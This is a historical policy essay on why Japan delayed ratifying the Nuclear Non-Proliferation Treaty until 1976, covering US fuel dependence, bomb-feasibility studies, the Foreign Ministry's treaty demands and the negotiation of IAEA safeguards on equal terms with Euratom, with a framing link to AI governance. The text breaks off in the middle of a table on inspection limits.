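# Japan's Delayed Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and What It Suggests for Allies with Frontier AI Ambitions

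## What the treaty asked of Japan, and why the country hesitated

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons while five keep them. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. *核兵器不拡散条約（NPT）*, a handbook chapter from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), lists 191 member states as of June 2016, including North Korea, whose membership is disputed. India, Israel and Pakistan were not members. Japan signed on 3 February 1970, but its parliament, the Diet, did not approve the treaty until 24 May 1976. Japan ratified it on 8 June.

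Japan had suffered the only nuclear attacks in history and had already renounced nuclear weapons as a matter of policy, yet it took more than six years to ratify the treaty. One explanation is that the government held out for better terms and joined when it got them. Another is that Japan relied on the United States for military protection and reactor fuel and could not risk staying out. Which explanation is right also matters for American allies that want frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day), since they may one day have to decide whether to join an agreement that limits it.

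### The articles that mattered

By signing a treaty, a government announces that it intends to join. Ratification, which in Japan needs the Diet's approval, makes the treaty binding, and the NPT sets no deadline for it. Two weeks after Japan signed, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the lower house that ratification would wait for full deliberation in the Diet. When the treaty's members held their first review conference in May 1975, Japan attended only as a signatory, with no part in the decisions. Only early signers could delay ratification in this way. A state that joined after the treaty came into force would have had to take both steps at once, according to Yu Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime*, which introduces 27 Foreign Ministry documents.

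The treaty has two classes of member. Nuclear-weapon states are those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and Japan could join only as one. Five of the treaty's articles bear on Japan's decision.

- In Article II a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, not to make them, and not to seek help in making them. The promise covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well, so a government cannot build a bomb and present it as a tool for digging canals.
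- In Article III it accepts safeguards, meaning international checks, on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. It must conclude an agreement for this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, alone or together with other states.
- Article IV contains the reward: an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and a promise by all members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.
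- Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.
- Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The same article provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty, so Japan was weighing a commitment that would run to 1995 at least.

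The duties were lopsided. Inspectors could check whether a state was keeping Articles II and III, but Article VI contained no date or number. A state that ratified late had to open talks with the IAEA by the day it ratified and bring the resulting agreement into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. A government with doubts about inspection therefore had good reason to settle the terms before ratifying, because afterwards it would be negotiating under a deadline.

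Article III also bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment for producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state, including those outside the treaty, unless safeguards apply. In practice, when the buyer had not joined, inspectors followed only the exported goods and the material that came from them. According to JAEA, by the 1980 review conference members resented this because they had opened everything to inspection while outsiders faced lighter requirements. Under these rules, the United States could have kept supplying fuel to Japan even if Japan never ratified, as long as Washington chose to and the IAEA could keep track of the fuel.

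### Enrichment, reprocessing and safeguards

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in an ordinary power reactor. Enrichment raises that share. A light-water reactor, the American design that became the most common type in the world, needs fuel with a few per cent uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs around 90 per cent. A plant that can enrich uranium for reactors can, with more work, enrich it for bombs.

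Reprocessing starts with spent reactor fuel. While fuel is in a reactor, some of its uranium-238 turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then be used in new reactor fuel or in a weapon. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. A country that masters enrichment or reprocessing for civilian reasons is much closer to a bomb than one that buys finished fuel and sends the waste away.

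Safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material from civilian to military use. They consist of material accounting, seals, cameras and inspections. Inspectors can report that plutonium is missing, but they cannot stop a government from taking it.

### Japan's position around 1970

Japan wanted both enrichment and reprocessing because it depended heavily on imported energy. According to JAERO, a Japanese foundation that publishes educational material on nuclear power, the country met 58 per cent of its energy needs from its own sources in 1960 but only 15 per cent in 1970, as it moved from domestic coal to oil. It had almost no oil of its own. The government's remedy was a large expansion of nuclear power, set out in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's long-term plan, *原子力の研究、開発及び利用に関する長期計画* (1972). Four nuclear power stations were running at the time. The planners expected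 about 32 gigawatts of capacity by fiscal 1980 and saw a need for 60 by 1985 and 100 by 1990, although nuclear electricity still cost more than electricity from oil.

Nearly all the uranium would have to come from abroad. The planners could name only one commercial supplier of enrichment in the non-communist world, the United States, and they thought it would reach full capacity around 1980. Japanese stations due to open before then would use uranium enriched in the United States. After that, the planners hoped to join an international enrichment venture and to produce some enriched uranium at home during the 1980s. They also wanted to reprocess spent fuel in Japan. Their first reprocessing plant was due to open in fiscal 1974. According to the chronology in ATOMICA (1998), an online nuclear encyclopaedia, it received its formal licence on 12 January 1970, three weeks before Japan signed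 the NPT. The plutonium recovered was meant for fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume, and for ordinary reactors until the breeders were ready.

Japan's reliance on American fuel had grown out of its choice of reactors. Its first commercial power reactor, which began operating at Tokai in 1966, was a British gas-cooled model that ran on natural uranium. The American light-water reactors that came next, through a new atomic agreement with the United States in 1968, needed enriched fuel. *The Chinese Nuclear Test and 'Atoms for Peace'* (2014), an article in a Japanese history-of-science journal, counts the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi among them.

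The agreement gave Japan a generous supply of fuel but restricted what it could do with that fuel after use. Its predecessor ("The World and Japan" Database, 1958) had capped the total American supply at 2,700 kilograms of uranium-235. The 1968 text, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *新日米原子力協力協定*, replaced the cap with a commitment to supply all the enriched uranium needed by a list of Japanese power reactors, at the price American users paid. But Japan could reprocess American-supplied fuel at home only after the two governments jointly determined that safeguards would work there. It also needed permission to send spent fuel to France or Britain, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. and Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact* (1987). The United States therefore had leverage over the fuel both before and after Japan used it.

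International inspectors were already working in Japan before it ratified the treaty. Its supply agreements with the United States, Britain and Canada all included safeguards, and according to an internal Foreign Ministry paper, *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1975), almost all of the country's nuclear material was already under IAEA safeguards. Article III would change the legal basis and reach of inspections, so Japanese negotiators had to consider how intrusive the new inspections would be and whether Western European competitors would face the same ones.

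The other major factor was Japan's alliance with the United States. Under their security treaty, the United States undertook to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, a commitment usually known as the nuclear umbrella. Sato had announced in December 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or let others bring them in, and these pledges became the Three Non-Nuclear Principles. In April 1970 his foreign minister, Kiichi Aichi, told a Diet committee that Japan needed a nuclear deterrent to supplement its own defences, and that the security treaty was the best way to have one. Japan was still giving priority to the American deterrent in 1975. The Japan Times' *Japan argued against declaring region nuke-free at 1975 U.N. forum* (2015) reports from declassified records that Japan opposed a nuclear-weapons-free zone in Northeast Asia because it might interfere with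 the movements of American warships.

### The case against joining

Many Japanese thought the treaty was a poor bargain. In *Intelligence Note From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the treaty had caused "the most profound soul-searching in Japan", at a time when the Japanese were also debating how credible the American deterrent was.

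Some critics objected that the treaty was unequal, because Japan would bind itself while China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, remained free to build more and had no intention of signing. Those who wanted to delay signature also complained that the treaty gave non-nuclear states no security guarantee and lasted too long. Others wanted to keep the option to build nuclear weapons later, which was known in the Japanese debate as the "free hand". A later government could revise the Three Non-Nuclear Principles because they were a policy, but a treaty would make the same restraint an obligation to other states.

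The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification*, a table drawn up on 30 August 1974, records the supporters' argument that the free hand was an illusion because going nuclear was so difficult and inadvisable. It adds that Japan could withdraw under Article X if its supreme interests demanded it. That is a fair reply on the legal point, but opponents could have objected that a Japan that left the treaty to build a bomb would have depended for its power stations' fuel on a country with strong reasons to stop the deliveries. The practical constraint on the free hand came from the fuel contracts and the alliance, and it would have applied with or without the NPT.

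Communists believed that the treaty would make Japan's subordination to the United States permanent, while conservatives in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) resented its limits on Japanese power. Industry feared intrusive inspections. Takeda describes how an industry subcommittee demanded in 1967 that inspectors be impartial and not disturb peaceful work. In the 1970s, Reikichi Nozawa, a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, was still warning that inspections would leak industrial secrets, and he saw no danger to the fuel supply if Japan stayed out of the treaty.

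By then the nuclear industry had changed its position. The ministry's 1974 table lists it among the supporters, on the grounds that membership would help secure fuel and international cooperation. Either the inspection terms had improved enough to satisfy the companies, or the companies had become more worried about fuel supply than about inspections.

### Two explanations and how to tell them apart

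The same alternatives apply to the country's decision as a whole. The inducement explanation is that Japan joined because the treaty's benefits and the terms Japan won made joining worthwhile. If so, Japan should have moved to ratify soon after winning a concession that changed something its companies or ministries cared about, and there should be signs that the government would have stayed out without it.

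According to the dependence explanation, Japan joined because it relied on the United States for protection and nuclear fuel and could not safely stay out. If so, the government should have moved toward ratification when Washington pressed or when fuel supply looked uncertain, and stalled when Washington seemed not to care. Internal papers should focus on the harm of staying out, and Japan should have ratified even if some of its conditions were met only on paper.

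Lists of reasons are weak evidence here, because officials who want a treaty ratified will use every argument that helps. For example, the ministry's January 1975 paper reported that equal treatment with other members in civilian nuclear work was finally in prospect, which fits the inducement explanation. About a page earlier, the ministry also urged membership as a way to remove uncertainty about American fuel. The order of events and what officials feared would happen if they did nothing are better evidence.

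The dependence explanation also covers two different relationships, one of which, reliance on American protection, could pull in either direction. Anyone who doubted the American nuclear umbrella had a reason to keep the option of building weapons, while those who trusted it had little use for that option and more to lose from a quarrel with Washington. The United States also had no obvious way to make its protection conditional on a signature, since it had its own reasons for defending Japan, including its bases there. Its influence would have worked through trust. Takeda cites a May 1973 paper in which the ministry's United Nations Bureau noted, in brackets, that ratification would strengthen mutual trust with the United States and the credibility of the American deterrent.

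Dependence on American fuel was more concrete. Since 1971, as both the 1974 table and the 1975 paper record, the supply contracts had allowed the American government to end deliveries that conflicted with its own obligations under the NPT. A supplier can delay a shipment of uranium without abandoning an ally, and the buyer can estimate when its reactors will run out of fuel. Japanese planners in 1972 had seen no other commercial source. Evidence for this kind of dependence should therefore be easier to find, in dated warnings, contract clauses and estimates of stocks.

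In practice, inducement and dependence were hard to separate, because the country offering the benefits could also withhold them. *The Chinese Nuclear Test and 'Atoms for Peace'* presents American help with civilian reactors as a way to prevent a Japanese bomb. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan-U.S. Civil Nuclear Agreement*, an editorial on the pact that later replaced the 1968 one, describes a simple exchange in which Japan received enriched uranium and technology and accepted restrictions on how it handled them.

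A rough way to separate inducements from threats is to ask what Japan already had. Equal inspection terms were new, and the IAEA had to grant them, so they come closest to a pure inducement. Japan already received uranium, so an offer to keep supplying it if Japan ratified is hard to distinguish from a threat to stop. The American preference for NPT members in nuclear assistance falls somewhere between, because it both rewarded joining and penalized staying out.

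Reprocessing is hard to classify under the test. Masako Toki, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writes that Japan would not sign until the United States had promised not to interfere with its pursuit of independent reprocessing. Such a promise would have been an inducement, but it would also have relaxed a restriction that Washington had itself imposed through the 1968 agreement and could enforce again. The United States kept its power to interfere. The Associated Press (2018) reports that Japan needed American permission at virtually every step until a new pact in 1988 gave it more freedom.

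## 1964 to 1970: how Japan lobbied over the treaty and then signed it

### China's bomb and Johnson's assurance

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, during the Tokyo Olympics. Prime Minister Hayato Ikeda thought the test would affect politics and psychology in Asia more than the military balance. Sato succeeded him on 9 November and met President Lyndon Johnson in Washington two months later. Their *Joint Statement Following Meetings With the Prime Minister of Japan* (American Presidency Project, 1965) reaffirmed the two countries' partnership in general terms.

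Sato was blunter in private. Declassified Japanese records, described in The Japan Times' *Sato wanted U.S. ready to nuke China*, show him asking Defense Secretary Robert McNamara for immediate nuclear retaliation if China and Japan went to war. He added that the United States could launch it from the sea. Johnson answered his request for protection with "You have my assurance", according to The Japan Times' *Stick to nonnuclear policy* (2008). Sato also told McNamara that Japan had no interest in having nuclear weapons and would not follow Charles de Gaulle, the French president who had championed a national arsenal. The evidence for the McNamara conversation comes only from the Japanese records. In Chugoku Shimbun's *Motives behind release of documents on “nuclear retaliation”*, the scholar Masaaki Gabe notes that the documents released by the American government do not confirm it. If the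 Japanese records are right, Sato had promised restraint more than three years before the NPT opened for signature, while asking the United States for protection.

### The studies of a Japanese bomb

The Cabinet Research Office, an intelligence agency under the Cabinet, had been commissioning outside experts to study nuclear questions since 1963. *Deliberations on Japanese Nuclear Policy During the Sato Administration* (Kishi 2018) lists 17 reports up to 1970. Several dealt with protests against American submarines or with civilian nuclear power. Kishi thinks three studies were especially important to policy on a Japanese bomb.

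Kei Wakaizumi, a scholar of international politics, finished the earliest study on 2 December 1964. He accepted that Japan had a logical case for its own bomb, because the American guarantee would look weaker once China had hydrogen bombs and rockets to carry them. But he argued that to face China and the Soviet Union alone, Japan would need a large nuclear force that could survive an attack, which it could not afford. He also expected strong American opposition and saw obstacles in public opinion, the constitution and the law on atomic energy. He concluded that Japan should rely on the United States, strengthen its conventional forces and keep its reactors and rockets advanced enough to build nuclear weapons if they became unavoidable.

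Kishi believes the paper influenced Sato's talks with Johnson the following month, but he infers this mainly from the timing. Sato certainly came to trust its author, Wakaizumi. According to Rostow's *Memorandum of Conversation Between the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) and Kei Wakaizumi*, Wakaizumi gave Rostow a letter from Sato that introduced Wakaizumi as a "confidential personal representative".

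The political scientist Teiji Yabe and Kiichi Saeki, a former head of the National Defense College, took their findings to Sato on 8 March 1967. In their paper, they advised him to cooperate with the treaty and rejected an independent bomb, which might signal distrust of the United States. They also recommended preparing in case American weapons had to be brought into Japan. Kishi found only the first seven pages of the paper.

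Evans (1967), a State Department intelligence analyst, saw more ambition in what was probably the same paper. In *Japanese Expert Considers Nuclear Defense*, he wrote that Saeki and his colleagues wanted Japan to support a treaty but reserve the right to produce nuclear weapons later. After studying their paper, Sato reportedly asked how long Japan would need to make a bomb once it decided to. Evans did not conclude that the government was about to do so, and Sato had reason to assess the option before deciding whether to give it up. In a December 1967 poll of the Japanese public that Hughes cited to Rusk, 60 per cent opposed Japanese nuclear weapons and 14 per cent favoured them.

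The third study was the most detailed. It was written by the nuclear chemist Hidetake Kakihana, the main author of its technical volume of September 1968, with the political scientists Yonosuke Nagai and Michio Royama and the journalist Hisashi Maeda. Japan could not enrich uranium, so it would have to use plutonium. The reactor at Tokai left roughly 100 kilograms of plutonium a year in its spent fuel, but this was under IAEA safeguards and Japan had no plant to separate it. The group estimated that a bomb would take six years and a missile guidance system at least eight. A modest force would cost 61.2 billion yen a year for ten years (about $170 million at the exchange rate of the time), and a small but advanced one 201.6 billion (about $560 million). The group concluded that it would be relatively easy to make a few plutonium bombs but not to build a useful deterrent.

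Royama's strategic volume followed in January 1970, weeks before Japan signed the NPT. Royama concluded that a Japanese bomb would not improve the country's security. Half of Japan's population and its main industries lay in one coastal belt, so the country could not withstand even one hydrogen bomb. France had one nuclear adversary and allies around it, while Japan faced both China and the Soviet Union, and a Japanese bomb would also alarm the United States.

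When the newspaper Asahi Shimbun revealed the study in 1994, it gave the impression that the government had secretly worked on a bomb. Kishi disputes this, because Royama published the second volume almost unchanged as a book chapter in March 1970 and the Cabinet Research Office printed it in its own journal that May. His evidence does not cover the technical volume. Minro Shigaki, the official who commissioned the research, said he had never intended to publish the findings. Nakatani (2019), in *The Development of US Extended Nuclear Deterrence over Japan*, attributes the silence partly to Shigaki's belief that any cabinet arguing for a Japanese bomb would fall at once.

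Nakatani also describes a 1968 study by defence officials and journalists working as a private group. It estimated that Tokai could supply plutonium for about twenty bombs a year, but advised against making them because they would be expensive and create mistrust abroad. Japan's advisers had therefore largely rejected a bomb before their government signed the treaty. Wakaizumi and Saeki wanted Japan to keep the capacity to reconsider, and much of that capacity lay in civilian industry. Kakihana's volume urged Japan to learn to enrich its own uranium, partly because the group expected sellers to dominate the world market by 1975. For anyone who thought this way, the treaty's rules on peaceful nuclear work mattered more than its ban on weapons.

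### What the Foreign Ministry asked for in 1966

The Foreign Ministry had assessed the military side of the treaty in *Regarding the Relationship between the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Issue and Japan’s Security (Draft)*, a paper dated 12 December 1966. The ministry's disarmament office saw no present need for a Japanese bomb. Japan also could not expect to buy one, because the only plausible seller was the United States, which the treaty would bar from selling whether or not Japan joined. But the office thought Japan might change its mind one day, so it called a time limit on the treaty vital.

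Four days later the ministry drew up instructions for lobbying Washington, the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Our Lobbying on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Draft)* (1966). Officials wanted all the nuclear powers to join, including China and France, and to declare that they would work towards disarmament. They asked for measures to protect non-nuclear states, regular review meetings, better international safeguards and an initial term of about five years. They also opposed any ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, the use of nuclear devices for engineering work. But they told their ambassador to present only two points as indispensable for Japan's entry:

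- The treaty must not take away a non-nuclear state's right to let another country station nuclear weapons on its soil, which the Japanese called "introduction".
- It must not stop non-nuclear states from consulting a nuclear power about nuclear planning, deployment and use.

Everything else was a "strong request". If the Americans asked whether the requests were conditions, the ambassador was to say that they were not, but that Japan would naturally take the result into account when deciding whether to sign.

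Both indispensable points protected the American alliance. Japan's stated policy was to refuse the introduction of nuclear weapons, but the security treaty allowed them in if Tokyo agreed in prior consultation, and officials thought that China might one day make this necessary. Washington also wanted to keep this option. It had governed Okinawa, Japan's southern island group, since the war, and was to return it without nuclear weapons. But in the secret *Agreed Minute to Joint Communique* (1969), which Sato and President Richard Nixon drew up when they agreed on the return, the American side stated that it would require the re-entry of nuclear weapons there in a great emergency.

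Japan was unlikely to lose either point. The disarmament office itself had noted that the United States kept tactical nuclear weapons in West Germany, had rejected Soviet objections to nuclear consultation within NATO, the Western military alliance, and would hardly accept a treaty that prohibited either. Washington therefore had its own reasons to defend the two demands that Japan could not do without, and meeting them required almost no concession from the Americans.

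### Inspections and trade secrets

The bargaining over inspections was harder. Japan did not belong to the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body negotiating the treaty, so it had to work through other governments. In April 1967 it sent a special envoy, Katsumi Ohno, to Washington. American talking points for his visit, listed in NonPro Archive's *Pages 270-278 from rg 0380 ud-wx-1343-q container 3* (2023), covered safeguards, the treaty's duration and disarmament. When the United States and the Soviet Union submitted matching drafts on 24 August 1967, they left the safeguards article blank, which gave Japan a chance to influence it.

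Takeda gives the fullest account of what followed. In July 1967 the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the nuclear companies that feared for their secrets, set up a committee on the treaty. Officials, reactor researchers and executives from firms including Toshiba then prepared together for a meeting with American experts in Tokyo on 1 and 2 November. Their instructions were to speak in favour of the NPT without committing Japan to anything, and to insist on a secure supply of uranium and freedom to use plutonium.

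The minutes run to nearly 100 pages and show clear disagreement over safeguards. The Americans proposed to improve them gradually once the treaty was in place. The Japanese wanted a thorough review beforehand, since the inspections would cover a country's entire nuclear programme. Company representatives complained that the IAEA's existing system did not necessarily protect industrial secrets, and the Americans answered that it did not interfere with running plants. The Japanese also worried that inspectors with discretion might treat one country more strictly than another, while the Americans saw that discretion as the reason there was no problem.

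West Germany had similar worries, and Foreign Minister Takeo Miki agreed with his German counterpart, Willy Brandt, that their experts should talk as well. Tokyo was lukewarm and sent less senior officials than it had to the American meeting. From 13 to 15 March 1968 the two delegations discussed safeguards, how to negotiate with the IAEA, and whether the treaty might prohibit things such as submarine reactors. They disagreed over Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose inspectors already checked West German plants. The Japanese argued that Euratom's inspections were less strict than the IAEA's, and the Germans denied it. Cooperation was limited because both countries wanted light inspections but West Germany might get them through a European system that Japan could not join, and because West German and Japanese companies competed with each other.

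### Shimoda's case against signing

Japan did not sign the treaty when it opened for signature. In May, its United Nations ambassador, Senjin Tsuruoka, had already endorsed the treaty's spirit but said that several points, including the balance of obligations, still needed the most thorough consideration. The Australian mission cabled his speech to its Department of External Affairs (1968).

In 1969, some in Tokyo were suggesting that Sato or his foreign minister might sign the treaty during a visit to the United States that autumn. Takezo Shimoda, the ambassador in Washington and until 1967 the Foreign Ministry's top official, wanted to keep waiting. He argued against signing during the visit in a top-secret cable of 10 July, *Issues concerning the Signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shimoda 1969).

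Shimoda pointed out that the new Nixon administration seemed less interested in the treaty than Johnson's had been, so Japan did not need to hurry for the sake of Okinawa or relations with Washington. He also thought that holding back gave Japan influence. Moscow had recently accepted Japan as a member of the Geneva disarmament committee, and he thought it would not have pressed so hard for Japan's membership if Japan had already signed. He doubted that the Soviet Union would listen as closely after Japan signed, which could matter when Japan raised the Northern Territories, the islands that Soviet forces had occupied in 1945. He rejected the argument that Japan should keep a free hand to build nuclear weapons. He wanted Japan and West Germany to stay outside the treaty for a while and use their economic strength and nuclear potential to push the existing nuclear powers towards disarmament.

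Shimoda wrote in the cable that Okinawa gave Japan no reason to rush, and the leverage he described was mostly over Moscow and, in the long run, over all the nuclear powers. The text therefore supports a weaker claim than Takeda's interpretation of it as a proposal to use signature as a bargaining chip in talks with Washington, including those over Okinawa.

Shimoda's plan depended on the treaty stalling. He predicted that the Soviet Union would not ratify it until West Germany had signed and ratified. *Japan opted out of nukes in 69* (The Japan Times, 2007) reports that less than two months later, on 4 September, Premier Aleksei Kosygin told Foreign Minister Aichi in Moscow that the Soviet Union had decided to ratify, and urged Japan to follow. Aichi replied that Japan could make nuclear weapons but that its people were firmly resolved not to. Shimoda was right that Moscow cared about Japan's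 signature, but withholding it was not going to stop the treaty.

### Testing the list of demands met

In October 1969 the Japanese Foreign Ministry's disarmament office prepared a case for signing, titled *How Our Claim was Incorporated into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The paper dates each Japanese approach to Washington and Moscow and concludes that the negotiators had adopted all of Japan's arguments except the one for equal safeguards on nuclear and non-nuclear states. The table compares the main requests of 1966 to 1968 with what happened.

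| Japan's request | Outcome | Other pressure or reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment to disarmament | Article VI | Other countries insisted on it too |
| Measures to protect non-nuclear states | American, Soviet and British declarations and a Security Council resolution | The ministry names no other sponsor |
| A pledge against the threat or use of force | A paragraph in the preamble | Mexico drafted it |
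| No harm to the US-Japan security treaty | No such restriction | NATO relied on the same freedoms |
| Protection for peaceful nuclear work | Article IV | Several countries asked for it |
| Safeguards in nuclear-weapon states | None required, but voluntary American and British offers in December 1967 | The Soviet Union refused |
| Safeguards on materials only, without harm to industry | Largely accepted | The ministry names no other sponsor |
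| Freedom to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions | Banned for non-nuclear states, with a promise to share the benefits | Mexico and others moved the promise into the main text |
| Review conferences every five years if a majority wants them | Accepted | Sweden and others later made similar requests |
| A right of withdrawal | Article X | The ministry names no other sponsor |
| An initial term of about five years | 25 years | Missing from the 1969 list |

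The ministry's conclusion was too generous even on its own evidence, since its list includes Japan's failure to get what it wanted on peaceful nuclear explosions. The list also omits Japan's request for a five-year term, although the disarmament office had called a time limit vital three years earlier. The treaty's term was 25 years, five times as long as Japan had requested. The treaty did include the right of withdrawal that Japan asked for in February 1967, which partly made up for the longer term.

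Japan may have influenced amendments that Mexico or Sweden sponsored. In an American record of a conversation with William Foster, the US arms control director, held by the National Security Archive, one speaker, apparently Foster, suggested that allies or unaligned states could propose some of the ideas raised by Japan and NATO members once the draft had been presented. But Foster told Miki in May 1967 that the right to peaceful use was going into the text because several countries wanted it.

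Japan's claim is strongest on review conferences. Foster had resisted a fixed five-year cycle in that May conversation. In September, Japanese diplomats proposed a formula close to the final one, before Sweden made its request. The evidence on the non-use of force is mixed. *Cablegram from Shaw to Department of External Affairs* (Shaw, 1968), an Australian diplomatic report, confirms that Tsuruoka was promoting a resolution on the principles of the United Nations Charter that spring and that the Soviet Union disliked it. This establishes that Japan lobbied, but not that Mexico was following its lead.

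The list was useful in domestic politics, whether or not it was accurate. On 17 March 1970, after Japan had signed, Aichi told an upper house committee that negotiators had paid particular attention to Japan's views on the disarmament article and the five-yearly reviews.

### Signing to keep ratification open

Nearly everything on the list had been in the treaty since the summer of 1968, but Japan waited another nineteen months to sign. By then the treaty was about to come into force, and once it did, Japan could no longer sign first and ratify later.

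Signing early let Japan negotiate safeguards with the IAEA as a prospective member while withholding ratification, which is why Nakatani calls the timing tactical. The delay also suited the LDP, which had agreed to the signing on condition that the treaty be carefully reviewed before ratification. Both diplomats who wanted Japan to join and conservatives who opposed joining could accept this arrangement.

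Officials had other reasons to sign. Nearly a hundred states had already done so, and according to JAEA the government worried that further delay would make others suspect it of planning a bomb. Nakatani adds that Japan expected easier access to nuclear materials as a member and saw a risk that suppliers would restrict exports if it stayed out. Dependence on foreign fuel was therefore already part of the argument in 1970, but the treaty's entry into force on 5 March better explains why Japan signed that February.

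Japan signed the treaty on 3 February 1970, the date given in the government's official statement. Takeda's guide puts the signing in March. In the statement, which JAEA reproduces in full, the government supported the treaty's purpose but objected that it let only the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. It grouped its concerns under three subjects and said it would pay close attention to them when it came to ratify.

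Japan called on the nuclear powers to take concrete disarmament measures under Article VI, and it urged France and China to join the treaty. It also insisted that nuclear powers must not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, and asked them to look for more effective security guarantees. Until it ratified the treaty, Japan would watch the progress of disarmament talks and how the Security Council's resolution worked in practice. The government did not say how much progress on disarmament or security would be enough.

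Japan's demand for equality in peaceful nuclear work was much more precise. Its safeguards agreement was not to be substantially less favourable than those that other members concluded with the IAEA "individually or jointly with other states", a phrase that covered the Euratom countries. The government would begin ratification only after taking full account of this point. It also wanted inspections to be simple, focus on key stages of the fuel cycle, use national control systems, protect industrial secrets and replace the separate checks under Japan's existing supply agreements. It opposed prohibiting or restricting any civilian activity merely because it could also help to make a bomb, a principle that would cover both enrichment and reprocessing. Neither the statement nor the 1969 list mentions the American promise on reprocessing that Toki describes.

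Of the three conditions, only equal treatment came with a standard Japan could check, by comparing its IAEA agreement to Euratom's. Japan began preliminary talks with the IAEA in 1972.

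## 1970 to 1976: winning the same inspections as Western Europe

Japan had first wanted equality with the nuclear powers. In 1969 its diplomats argued that the United States and the other nuclear-weapon states should face the same inspections as everyone else, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s papers* (2012). The Americans resisted strongly, so Japan instead asked for the same treatment the IAEA gave Euratom, the standard in its 1970 statement.

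### Why Euratom set the standard

David Fischer, who ran the IAEA's external relations from 1957 to 1977, recalls that Euratom had a working safeguards system from 1958, while the IAEA had none until several years after 1957. The United States accepted Euratom's right to inspect its own members. The IAEA's first director, Sterling Cole, fought this because he expected other regions to demand the same privilege.

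West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were determined to keep this arrangement. When they signed the NPT, they declared that any agreement with the IAEA must leave Euratom's rights and obligations intact. The preamble of their eventual agreement records this declaration (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark*, 1973). They also argued that a full IAEA team would repeat the work of Euratom's inspectors, who already checked the accounts and measured the material in European plants. The IAEA could instead verify Euratom's findings, attend some of its inspections and send fewer people.

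This meant that a West German manufacturer would deal mainly with familiar inspectors from a European body, while IAEA inspectors would do the whole job at its Japanese competitor, with more days of disruption and more outsiders close to the company's processes. Japan doubted Euratom's rigour, and according to Takeda, Foster told Miki in May 1967 that the United States did not consider Euratom's safeguards truly international and thought the Soviet objections to them were reasonable. Japan could not join Euratom, so it needed the IAEA to treat Japanese government inspectors as it treated Euratom's.

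### The model agreement of 1971

Before the IAEA could negotiate with individual governments, it had to settle what inspections under the NPT would involve. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, a committee reached a generally acceptable solution after 82 sessions. The Board of Governors then told the director general to use this solution as the basis for negotiations with non-nuclear members of the treaty. The text is in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Specialists usually call it by its information circular number, INFCIRC/153.

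Until then, IAEA safeguards had applied to particular plants or shipments. Under the new model they would cover a country's whole fuel cycle, but inspectors would verify the material at certain strategic points, as the IAEA later explained. Japan would therefore open its whole fuel cycle to inspection but gain limits on what inspectors could do. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1977), the text that Japan eventually signed, follows the model closely and shows how these limits work.

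- **State accounting.** The government keeps accounts of all nuclear material and gives them to the IAEA, which verifies them and makes full use of the national system. Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas". Operators measure what enters and leaves each area and periodically take stock of what remains. Any difference between the accounts and the stocktake is "material unaccounted for".
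- **Strategic points.** In routine inspections, the IAEA's staff may visit only agreed locations where they can obtain the measurements they need. They may also examine the records.
- **Trade secrets.** The IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial information. Japan can ask for a separate balance area around a sensitive process, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out. It can also keep sensitive design documents in Japan and let the IAEA study them there.
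- **Limits on inspection effort.** Paragraph 80 caps the time that routine inspectors may spend at each plant in a year.

These provisions met several of Japan's requests. At the United Nations in 1968, Japan had asked for safeguards "simplified and mechanized as much as practicable", according to the cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs. In January 1975 the Japanese Foreign Ministry claimed that the model fully reflected Japan's position. The model's text supports this claim better than the ministry's 1969 list of successes supported its claim that year, although West German companies had also wanted light inspections and benefited equally.

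### How many days an inspector could stay

Paragraph 80 caps inspection time in man-days. One man-day allows a single inspector up to eight hours at a plant, and 300 man-days make a man-year. The cap depends on how much material the plant handles, measured in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium enriched to 3 per cent, typical for reactor fuel, therefore counts as 1,000 × 0.03², or 0.9 effective kilograms.

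Plants with no more than five effective kilograms receive at most one routine inspection a year. For plants with more, the annual maximum is as follows, where *E* is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater.

| Type of plant | Maximum routine inspection per year |
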